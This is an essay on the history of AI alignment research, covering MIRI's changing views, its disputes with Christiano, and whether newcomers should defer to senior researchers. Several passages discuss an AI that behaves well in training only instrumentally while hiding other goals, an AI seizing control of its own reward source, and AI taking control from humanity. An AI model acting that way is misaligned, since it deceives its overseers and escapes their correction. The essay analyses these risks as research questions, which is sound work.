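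MIRI had meanwhile moved closer to Christiano on what AGI would look like. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and they now found it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms, which is nearly the definition of prosaic AGI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

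One MIRI researcher publicly disagreed with the new priorities. The researcher wanted to hire more people to do experiments and expected more benefit from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from trying to get strong regulation within three years. MIRI's leaders did not dismiss all experimental work. They had helped set up an office for Redwood Research, which runs safety experiments on language models, and often encouraged engineers to apply there. But they also asked governments to stop the AI companies' main project, so they presumably did not think safety teams inside those companies could make it safe.

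In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that training would give AI systems strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high scores, and that in a superintelligence these drives would be lethal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that this concern has force but finds it less worrying than they do. The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book critically, also thought the risk was high, but in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* he objected that the book went much further than saying so.

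### Whether MIRI's view stayed the same

MIRI already held in its 2014 agenda that people cannot safely rely on a powerful system they do not understand, and that judgement is still central to the 2025 book. MIRI's hopes changed much more. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would clear up enough of the confusion before AGI arrived. By early 2024 MIRI thought the whole field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough.

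Yudkowsky also stopped believing that theory could solve the problem. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, the theorist Vanessa Kosoy had classed him with those who hope to solve alignment problems on paper before they appear in real systems. He replied that solutions on paper would not work either. He advised humanity to "back off and augment", that is, to stop work on advanced AI, find ways to make people more intelligent, and leave the problem to those people.

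Deep learning's success helped make MIRI more pessimistic. In a 2023 debate about GPT-4, Yudkowsky called AI's emergence from deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because deep learning is so opaque. He saw language models as a small piece of good news, though, since researchers might find a way to make ordinary sentences an essential part of how a system thinks.

Suppose two researchers agree that alignment has a 50% chance of success if AGI comes from a more transparent design. If AGI comes from deep learning, one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 60%.

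| Chance that AGI comes from deep learning | Chance of success, first researcher | Chance of success, second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 53% |
| 95% | 7% | 60% |

Both researchers learn the same thing about AGI, and neither changes their mind about how hard it is to align a neural network. Yet one becomes much more pessimistic and the other slightly more optimistic. This is why MIRI could come to agree with Christiano about what AGI would look like without becoming more hopeful about prosaic alignment.

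### GPT-4 and human values

Matthew Barnett thought language models should have made MIRI more optimistic. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he pointed out how often MIRI's older writings had stressed the difficulty of specifying what people want. In a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish comes true when she flies out of the building. A better wish would specify that she survives, without burns, and so on through a very long list. GPT-4's behaviour seems to reflect most of this list. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually follows instructions as the user meant them.

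Barnett distinguished between two tasks. One is to produce a function that a computer can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The other is to make an AI care about those ratings. The first task takes more than understanding human values, because an AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its ratings openly, so Barnett thought the first task was turning out to be much easier than MIRI had suggested. He quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He was not accusing MIRI of having thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

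Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into its preferences. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, his colleague Rob Bensinger argued that these were different problems. An AI with false beliefs about human psychology will make bad predictions, and whatever caused those beliefs will probably cause errors in other subjects too, but an AI can be just as good at astrophysics without caring about people. Steinhardt had made much the same argument in 2015.

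One reader objected that training can penalise bad behaviour just as it penalises bad predictions. If half of the training examples reward an AI for treating people well, the reader argued, it will lose points whenever it does not. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that is trained to make diamonds but actually wants to calculate digits of pi. If it works out that its programmers want diamonds, and that making them is the best way to eventually get what it wants, it will make as many diamonds as an AI that really wants them. Training then cannot favour one over the other. Training can shape behaviour in great detail, as the reader said, but this does not establish the motives behind it. Christiano had already accepted this point in 2022, when he wrote that, above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training.

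Soares objected for a different reason. He thought that rating outcomes as well as an ordinary person was not enough, because a superintelligence would search for whatever outcome got the highest rating. A function that works well on everyday questions could fail badly under such a search, for example by giving a top rating to an outcome that looked wonderful to people and was actually terrible. He also recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any other kind, so GPT-4's answers had not surprised him.

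On MIRI's side, Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspected that this expectation explained their older view, because if AI learns to understand English only just before it becomes superintelligent, nobody has time to use that understanding for alignment. This is the strongest part of his case, since researchers have had years to work with systems that understand English well and are not superintelligent.

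The two sides disagreed about how much this helps. One defender of MIRI compared consulting GPT-4 with writing a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good. The program would be very short, but nobody would think it had solved part of the alignment problem. Critics answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be built into the system making the decision. That is an advantage, but the system's goals would still have to depend on the model's answer.

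Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to take control of whatever produced its ratings. Barnett thought people could prevent this, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and because less dangerous AI tools could help them. They had returned to the question that divided Christiano and MIRI in 2016. GPT-4 therefore weakened one of MIRI's supporting arguments much more than it weakened MIRI's conclusion.

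### What Christiano accepted

Christiano, the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) with nineteen points of agreement and a longer list of disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, possibly soon and abruptly. He thought no existing plan for alignment was particularly likely to work without a lot of changes. He also agreed that many alignment projects did not address the key difficulties, partly because people chose whatever was most tractable. Wentworth made the same complaint two years later, but as a critic of the field.

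Most of the disagreements were about how the research would go. Yudkowsky had argued that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano accepted this, but thought they could still learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers could already study small-scale versions of alignment failures. He expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it could overpower humanity. By the time it could double the speed of AI research, he thought, it should also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check an AI's alignment work. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with one.

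A MIRI researcher has since partly agreed with the machine-learning side on one of these points. Christiano considered natural selection a weak analogy for training an AI, because people can shape training deliberately. In the debate over the 2025 book, MIRI's Max Harms agreed that the analogy was imperfect and of limited value, though he still found it informative (Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*).

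Christiano also questioned how much MIRI could learn from its own failures. Its researchers had looked for a formula for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, without finding one. Christiano thought this was weak evidence that no solution existed, because few people had worked on the problem and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. By the same reasoning, the failure of the 2017 project shows little about whether someone else could find an alternative to gradient descent.

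### Why MIRI was not persuaded

MIRI largely came to accept that AGI might come from machine learning, which was the claim that evidence could most easily decide. It gave AlphaGo and the GPT models as its reasons, so this is a better example of circumstance than of persuasion. The prosaic case failed to convince the people who had debated it longest that the research could succeed, which looks bad for it. But Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the most serious proposals. If so, years of argument had not made Yudkowsky an expert on Christiano's plans. Hubinger, who studied those plans closely while at MIRI, chose to work on them.

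Kosoy's review is stronger evidence against the prosaic case, because she discusses the proposals in detail and still doubts them. One of her objections is that training AI to imitate people wastes resources. A model that learns to predict human writing has to learn whether each author uses British or American spelling as well as whether their answers are correct. An AI trained only to get the right answer could skip the spelling, so it should need far fewer resources and might outcompete the imitator, even though the imitator is safer. She also doubts that people can check a complicated argument by looking at small pieces of it, since they may need to understand the whole before any piece makes sense. Finally, nobody knows exactly when a neural network that works in training will work elsewhere, and as with a rocket, anything its designers overlook is much more likely to make it fail than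 to make it work better than planned.

Another explanation, that MIRI was slow to change its mind, is partly true of its views on AI's abilities. MIRI spent about three years looking for a replacement for gradient descent while OpenAI was building GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its staff later admitted that the early progress in language and the quality of GPT-4 had surprised them. But in 2017 MIRI began to expect AGI sooner, and it abandoned its main project when it wasn't working.

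It is much less clear that MIRI should have changed its mind about whether alignment will succeed. Christiano would expect a helpful chatbot, but someone at MIRI could also expect one from a system too weak to gain anything by deceiving people. Suppose such a chatbot had a 90% chance of appearing under Christiano's view and an 80% chance under MIRI's. After seeing one, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should favour Christiano's by only 53% to 47%. The actual percentages are unknown, partly through MIRI's own fault. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano. Without such predictions, it is too easy to say afterwards that nothing was surprising.

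The best explanation is that the field changed its work without settling this question. As Christiano noted, companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so they can succeed commercially without anyone finding out who is right. The newcomers who did most to change the field did not need to refute MIRI before they started. By the early 2020s, the field had almost entirely turned to studying machine learning, but Christiano still thought nobody knew how hard the alignment problem was.

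### Theory outside MIRI

Researchers have kept working on agent foundations since MIRI lost confidence in it. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. Any agent smaller than the world it lives in has this problem. Kosoy thinks that current AI lacks several important features of human learning, so she expects AGI later than Christiano or Yudkowsky does. This gives her more hope that theory will be ready in time. Theorists also have their own conference, ILIAD, which Wentworth praised in 2024 as an exception to the field's general direction.

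Christiano returned to theory. When Filan interviewed him in 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on how to get an AI to report what it knows. This led to an attempt to formalise *heuristic arguments*, which estimate the answer to a mathematical question without proving it. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If primes were scattered at random, a number and the number two above it would both be prime about once in 190 cases. But if the first is an odd prime, the second must be odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and changes the estimate to about one in 95. Accounting for division by three changes it to about one in 127. Each observation improves the estimate without proving it. A similar method might help researchers estimate what a neural network will do in situations too numerous to test.

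This is close to logical uncertainty, which Christiano wrote a report on for MIRI in 2014. A researcher can read every parameter of a neural network without knowing what it will do, much as someone can see every lever of a Rube Goldberg machine without having worked out where the ball will fall. Kosoy doubts that the project will work. She thinks Christiano is repeating a mistake common in MIRI's research by modelling reasoning on formal proof, when people mostly reason by experimenting and building models of what they find. She also noted that his work on getting AIs to report what they know had not yet produced a complete solution, even by his own standards.

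Ngo's proposal to apply agent foundations to neural networks is more general. The theory would then address the opacity that led MIRI to look for an alternative to gradient descent, but it would still have to overcome Dewey's 2017 objection about the lack of practical successes.

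## How much credit newcomer dissent deserves

Christiano was young, and still a graduate student, when he began to disagree with MIRI, but he was hardly a newcomer. According to *What just happened?*, he had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013. He came to an early MIRI workshop with an idea for using probabilities to get around Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists him first among its four authors, ahead of Yudkowsky, and he presented the work at Harvard that October (MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) has the video). He had helped to build the research programme he dissented from, so his dissent can't reasonably be put down to a failure to understand it.

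### Four kinds of credit

Dissenters can deserve credit for at least four things: being right early, having good reasons at the time, changing the field's direction, and changing the timing or content of its work. Suppose two neighbours smell smoke, and one calls the fire brigade a minute before the other would have. The caller was right and had a good reason to call. The brigade would have come anyway, but the earlier call brought it a minute sooner, which may have saved the house or made no difference.

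Christiano was right early about some things, such as his forecast of a gradual takeoff. Ngo thinks events have also vindicated the idea of prosaic AGI, because AI has come much closer to AGI without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Christiano only gave prosaic AGI a probability of more than 10%. If it arrives, a 10% forecast will have been five times better than a 2% forecast and five times worse than a 50% forecast. By 2016 some people at AI companies were already much more confident in deep learning than he was, so he was early mainly by the standards of alignment researchers. His view that prosaic alignment is feasible has not yet been confirmed, and MIRI still rejects it.

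Christiano's reasons are easier to judge because their quality does not depend on what happened later. A 10% chance of prosaic AGI would have justified some research even if deep learning had stalled in 2017. He also gave detailed reasons for doubting MIRI's priorities. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from his AI control blog that survives on Arbital, discusses a central problem on MIRI's agenda: how an agent can trust a smarter successor or a modified version of itself. He was not convinced that the problem was especially important.

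Christiano asked readers to imagine an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. If it considered building a successor, it would have to estimate the successor's value, as it would any other quantity. It would not consistently guess too high or too low, so it would weigh the risks about as well as a person would. He concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could safely leave it to the AI.

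One objection is that an AI might change itself billions of times, so each change would have to be almost perfectly safe. Christiano replied that ten changes that each make a system 30% more efficient make it nearly 14 times as efficient overall, and that by then the early safety work is obsolete. The relevant number of changes is therefore closer to tens than to billions. If failures are independent, a 90% chance of getting through ten changes safely requires each to be about 99% reliable. The same chance over a billion changes would require each to have only about a one in ten billion chance of failure.

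He also questioned why an agent should need a formal proof that its own reasoning is sound. People trust themselves because of their track record. An agent could treat its earlier judgement as strong evidence, like the opinion of a wise colleague, and still let new information override it.

These were good reasons, though not decisive ones. The argument starts with an AI that already shares human values, which nobody knew how to build. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that MIRI should have worked on other parts of the problem first. But Christiano said which of his claims were intuitions and went through the counterarguments one at a time, which gave MIRI something specific to answer. Soares took the dispute seriously. When MIRI (2016) answered questions from the public that October, he said he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled theory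 of how it reasons. Both men saw this as one of the central reasons they had chosen different projects.

The circumstance explanation doesn't reduce either of these kinds of credit. If someone else would have made the case for prosaic alignment in 2018, Christiano was still right in 2016 and his reasons were no worse. But he changed the field's direction only if it would have gone somewhere else without him, which is unlikely because several other groups were starting safety research on machine learning at about the same time. If the field had a 90% chance of turning anyway, he could have raised that chance by at most ten percentage points, and he would have to share the credit for that increase with people such as Amodei.

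Christiano has worried about taking too much credit. In his *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain why. He thought the most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. They might have felt they had to engage with his writing before anyone would take them seriously, or he might have claimed ideas that they would have developed further.

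The evidence supports giving more credit for the content of the field's work than for its timing. Most of that credit is for research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The effect on timing is harder to estimate. He clearly changed some people's minds, including Shah's and probably Dewey's, sooner than deep learning's results would have. The whole field may plausibly have moved a year or two sooner as a result, but nobody has a good way to measure the combined effect of such cases.

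One of Ngo's complaints shows why the four kinds of credit should be kept separate. He argues that people took Christiano's successful predictions and general thoughtfulness as evidence in favour of OpenAI's research and overall strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team. But a person can be right about what AGI will look like without being right about which company should build it, or whether anyone should. In his 2021 answer, Christiano had said he might do harm in a similar way, by providing "social cover for irresponsible projects" that wanted to look as if they were contributing to alignment.

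### Why one success is poor evidence

Even if Christiano deserves every kind of credit, that does not mean other newcomers should dissent. People remember dissenters who turned out to be right much better than those who were wrong, so the examples that come to mind are a biased sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people dissent from a field's main view and 5 of them are right. Years later, people remember 80% of those who were right and 5% of those who were wrong. That is 4 of the 5 who were right and, on average, 4.75 of the 95 who were wrong. About 46% of the remembered dissenters were right, compared with 5% of all dissenters, so someone who judged by famous cases would greatly overestimate how often dissenters are right.

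The figure of 46% depends heavily on how quickly people forget mistakes:

| Wrong dissenters whom people remember | Remembered dissenters who were right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 81% |

In every row, only 5% of the dissenters were right. That people still talk about a dissenter may be good evidence about that person, but it isn't evidence about someone who starts to dissent tomorrow, because nobody has had time to forget them.

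Nobody has a list of everyone who disagreed with MIRI between 2010 and 2016, so the real success rate is unknown. It may well be higher than 5% among people who had first done good work in the programme they rejected. If so, Christiano's example supports listening to people who understand a programme well enough to contribute to it and still think it has the wrong priorities, rather than the broader lesson that newcomers should dissent.

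He was not the only such person. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Wei Dai lists several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements that Dai thought were obvious mistakes even at the time. One was the belief that a small team could win the race to AGI while also making it safe. Another was announcing this aim without worrying enough that it would inspire others to try the same thing. Dai had argued against these judgements in posts and comments. An estimate of how often dissent succeeds would have to include objections like these as well as the one that became a research programme.

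### Whether new researchers should defer

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a newcomer should trust senior people or form an *inside view*, an opinion worked out from the arguments. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thinks that people often wildly overrate inside views. In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (2022), he predicts that a majority vote among five smart, respected alignment researchers on any question would be right more often than the vast majority of people's own views. An inside view feels true to the person who holds it, but many inside views contradict one another. Nobody is close to being an expert on everything that affects when AGI will arrive, including economics, hardware and international relations.

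The vote works best if the five reach their opinions separately. If each of them is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them got their opinion from the fifth, the vote is unanimous but right only 70% of the time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, describes this danger in *Dangers of deference* (2022). When many people in a group defer, they count the same evidence several times because they hear it from several colleagues. They also make the same mistakes, so worthwhile alternatives go unexplored.

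In 2016, Benson-Tilsen would have explained working on decision theory by talking about what sorts of agents are possible and how to set an AI's values. *The problem of graceful deference* gives a better answer: "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", along with an interest in the subject and some mathematical training. The first explanation was also true, but it wasn't the main reason. Benson-Tilsen thinks this kind of deference led people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI.

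If this was common at MIRI, part of the agreement that Christiano faced was one person's opinion repeated by several people. Some of the support for agent foundations would also never have rested on its arguments, so it could have faded without anyone refuting them. Benson-Tilsen's modest remedy is that people can go on deferring as long as they say so, because listeners can then examine what Yudkowsky thinks instead of a consensus that may not exist. The same applies to newer opinions, such as the belief that AGI is less than ten years away.

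Rohin Shah objected to Nanda's advice for a different reason. He thinks a researcher needs an inside view to do good research, whether or not it is more accurate than an expert's. If a newcomer asks an expert what to work on and the expert says "robustness", the expert has in mind a detailed picture of what could go wrong and what might help. The newcomer, who lacks that picture, may well make neural networks robust in a way that is useless for alignment. Shah supposes that the newcomer has a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, but a 50% chance on a problem the newcomer has personally thought through. The expert is more likely to be right about which problem matters more, but robustness would have to be 50 times as important to be the better choice.

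Shah added that the newcomer might do even more good by working on the expert's agenda if the expert could mentor them. This exception is large because most people now enter the field through programmes that provide a mentor. MATS, for instance, has generally not accepted people without one. Nanda agreed that anyone who hopes to lead research should form an inside view, and explained that he had also been writing for people in less technical jobs. The two men therefore disagreed less about researchers than their first statements suggest.

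Senior researchers on both sides of the old dispute have told newcomers to think for themselves. Asked in 2016 what makes an ideal MIRI researcher, Soares described someone who has their own big-picture views about what aligned AI requires, whose views hold up well under scrutiny, and who works towards solving the whole problem rather than just picking whatever looks interesting. MIRI did make some room for such views. Soares described its machine-learning programme as a natural result of hiring people with their own perspectives on alignment. Still, MIRI's leaders decided whose views had survived scrutiny, and an organisation can sincerely ask for independent thinking while mostly hiring people whose conclusions it finds reasonable.

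Christiano gave similar advice in 2021. He thought so little relevant work had been published that junior researchers might as well read nearly all of it and try to reach their own views on the core questions. He also recommended learning machine learning properly and making a small piece of progress alone, such as proving a minor theorem or extending an existing experiment. He had started that way himself. Working towards small results may be the most useful part of his advice for would-be dissenters, because the results can show them and others whether their judgement is any good.

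Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) tells newcomers to defer as little as possible, especially about background assumptions, which people may build a career on for years without examining. But it also warns against lazy dissent. A newcomer who asks "what even is alignment?" has often just picked the easiest assumption to question, and so avoids hearing what a more experienced person is trying to explain. Benson-Tilsen suggests repeatedly inventing complete proposals for safe AGI and finding out why they fail, before settling on one part of the problem. The suggested reading is Yudkowsky's less mathematical work and not much else. That seems an odd way to keep people from deferring to Yudkowsky, and Christiano's longer reading list would expose them to more disagreement.

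Newcomers can also learn to think like someone else before deciding whether to agree. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, advice written for research fellows, recommends reading one senior researcher for about five hours a week, until the reader can predict what that person would say about a new question and why. The four people it suggests are Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A newcomer today might therefore study Christiano's views much as an earlier one studied Yudkowsky's.

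A newcomer's circumstances matter as well as the advice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving. A researcher there who rejects the field's assumptions may lose both a mentor and a grant, since funders' preferences help determine who stays. Christiano risked less when he disagreed with MIRI. He was a doctoral student in a department that had no stake in the dispute, and he could have had a career in theoretical computer science if nobody in alignment had agreed with him.

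### Forming a view and acting on it

Much of the disagreement about deference is easier to resolve if people separate forming a view from acting on it. A newcomer can form an opinion, notice that most experts disagree, and conclude that the experts are probably right. They might still have good reason to work on the unpopular approach.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, and everyone agrees that the first has a 70% chance of being the right one and the second 30%. Extra people usually add less and less, so suppose also that progress on an approach grows with the square root of the number of researchers, meaning that four times as many people get twice as far. If all 100 work on the first approach, the expected score is 0.7 × 10, or 7. The best division puts about 84 on the first and 16 on the second, for a score of about 7.6. The field is therefore right to have those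 16 on the second approach, even though everyone, including them, thinks it is probably the wrong one.

Dissent can be useful in this way even when it is wrong, because it maintains a group of people who know another approach's literature and open problems in case the main one fails. By this standard, Christiano's early work on prosaic alignment would have been worthwhile even if AGI had turned out to need a new theory of intelligence. The same argument now favours agent foundations, because few people still work on it. But an idea does not deserve researchers just because it is unpopular. If the second approach had a 1% chance of being right instead of 30%, it should get less than one person in 100.

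Christiano was still in the minority in 2021, this time as a theorist. He saw about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful machine-learning systems. By his account, most people around him thought this unlikely but were "still excited for you to try", so he didn't have to convince them before he started.

Acting on a minority view is harder to justify when a mistake would harm other people. A theorist who spends ten years on the wrong approach mostly wastes their own time and a funder's money. Someone who helps build more powerful AI because they consider the usual fears exaggerated puts everyone else at risk too. Christiano doubted that alignment researchers did much harm this way. He pointed out that even if he worked full-time on speeding up AI, he would be a small part of a large effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work on alignment.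 One reader replied that this underestimates people who are right about something the rest of the field has missed, because they could contribute as much as a far larger group. If alignment researchers saw before others how far deep learning would go, they could also do more than most to speed it up.
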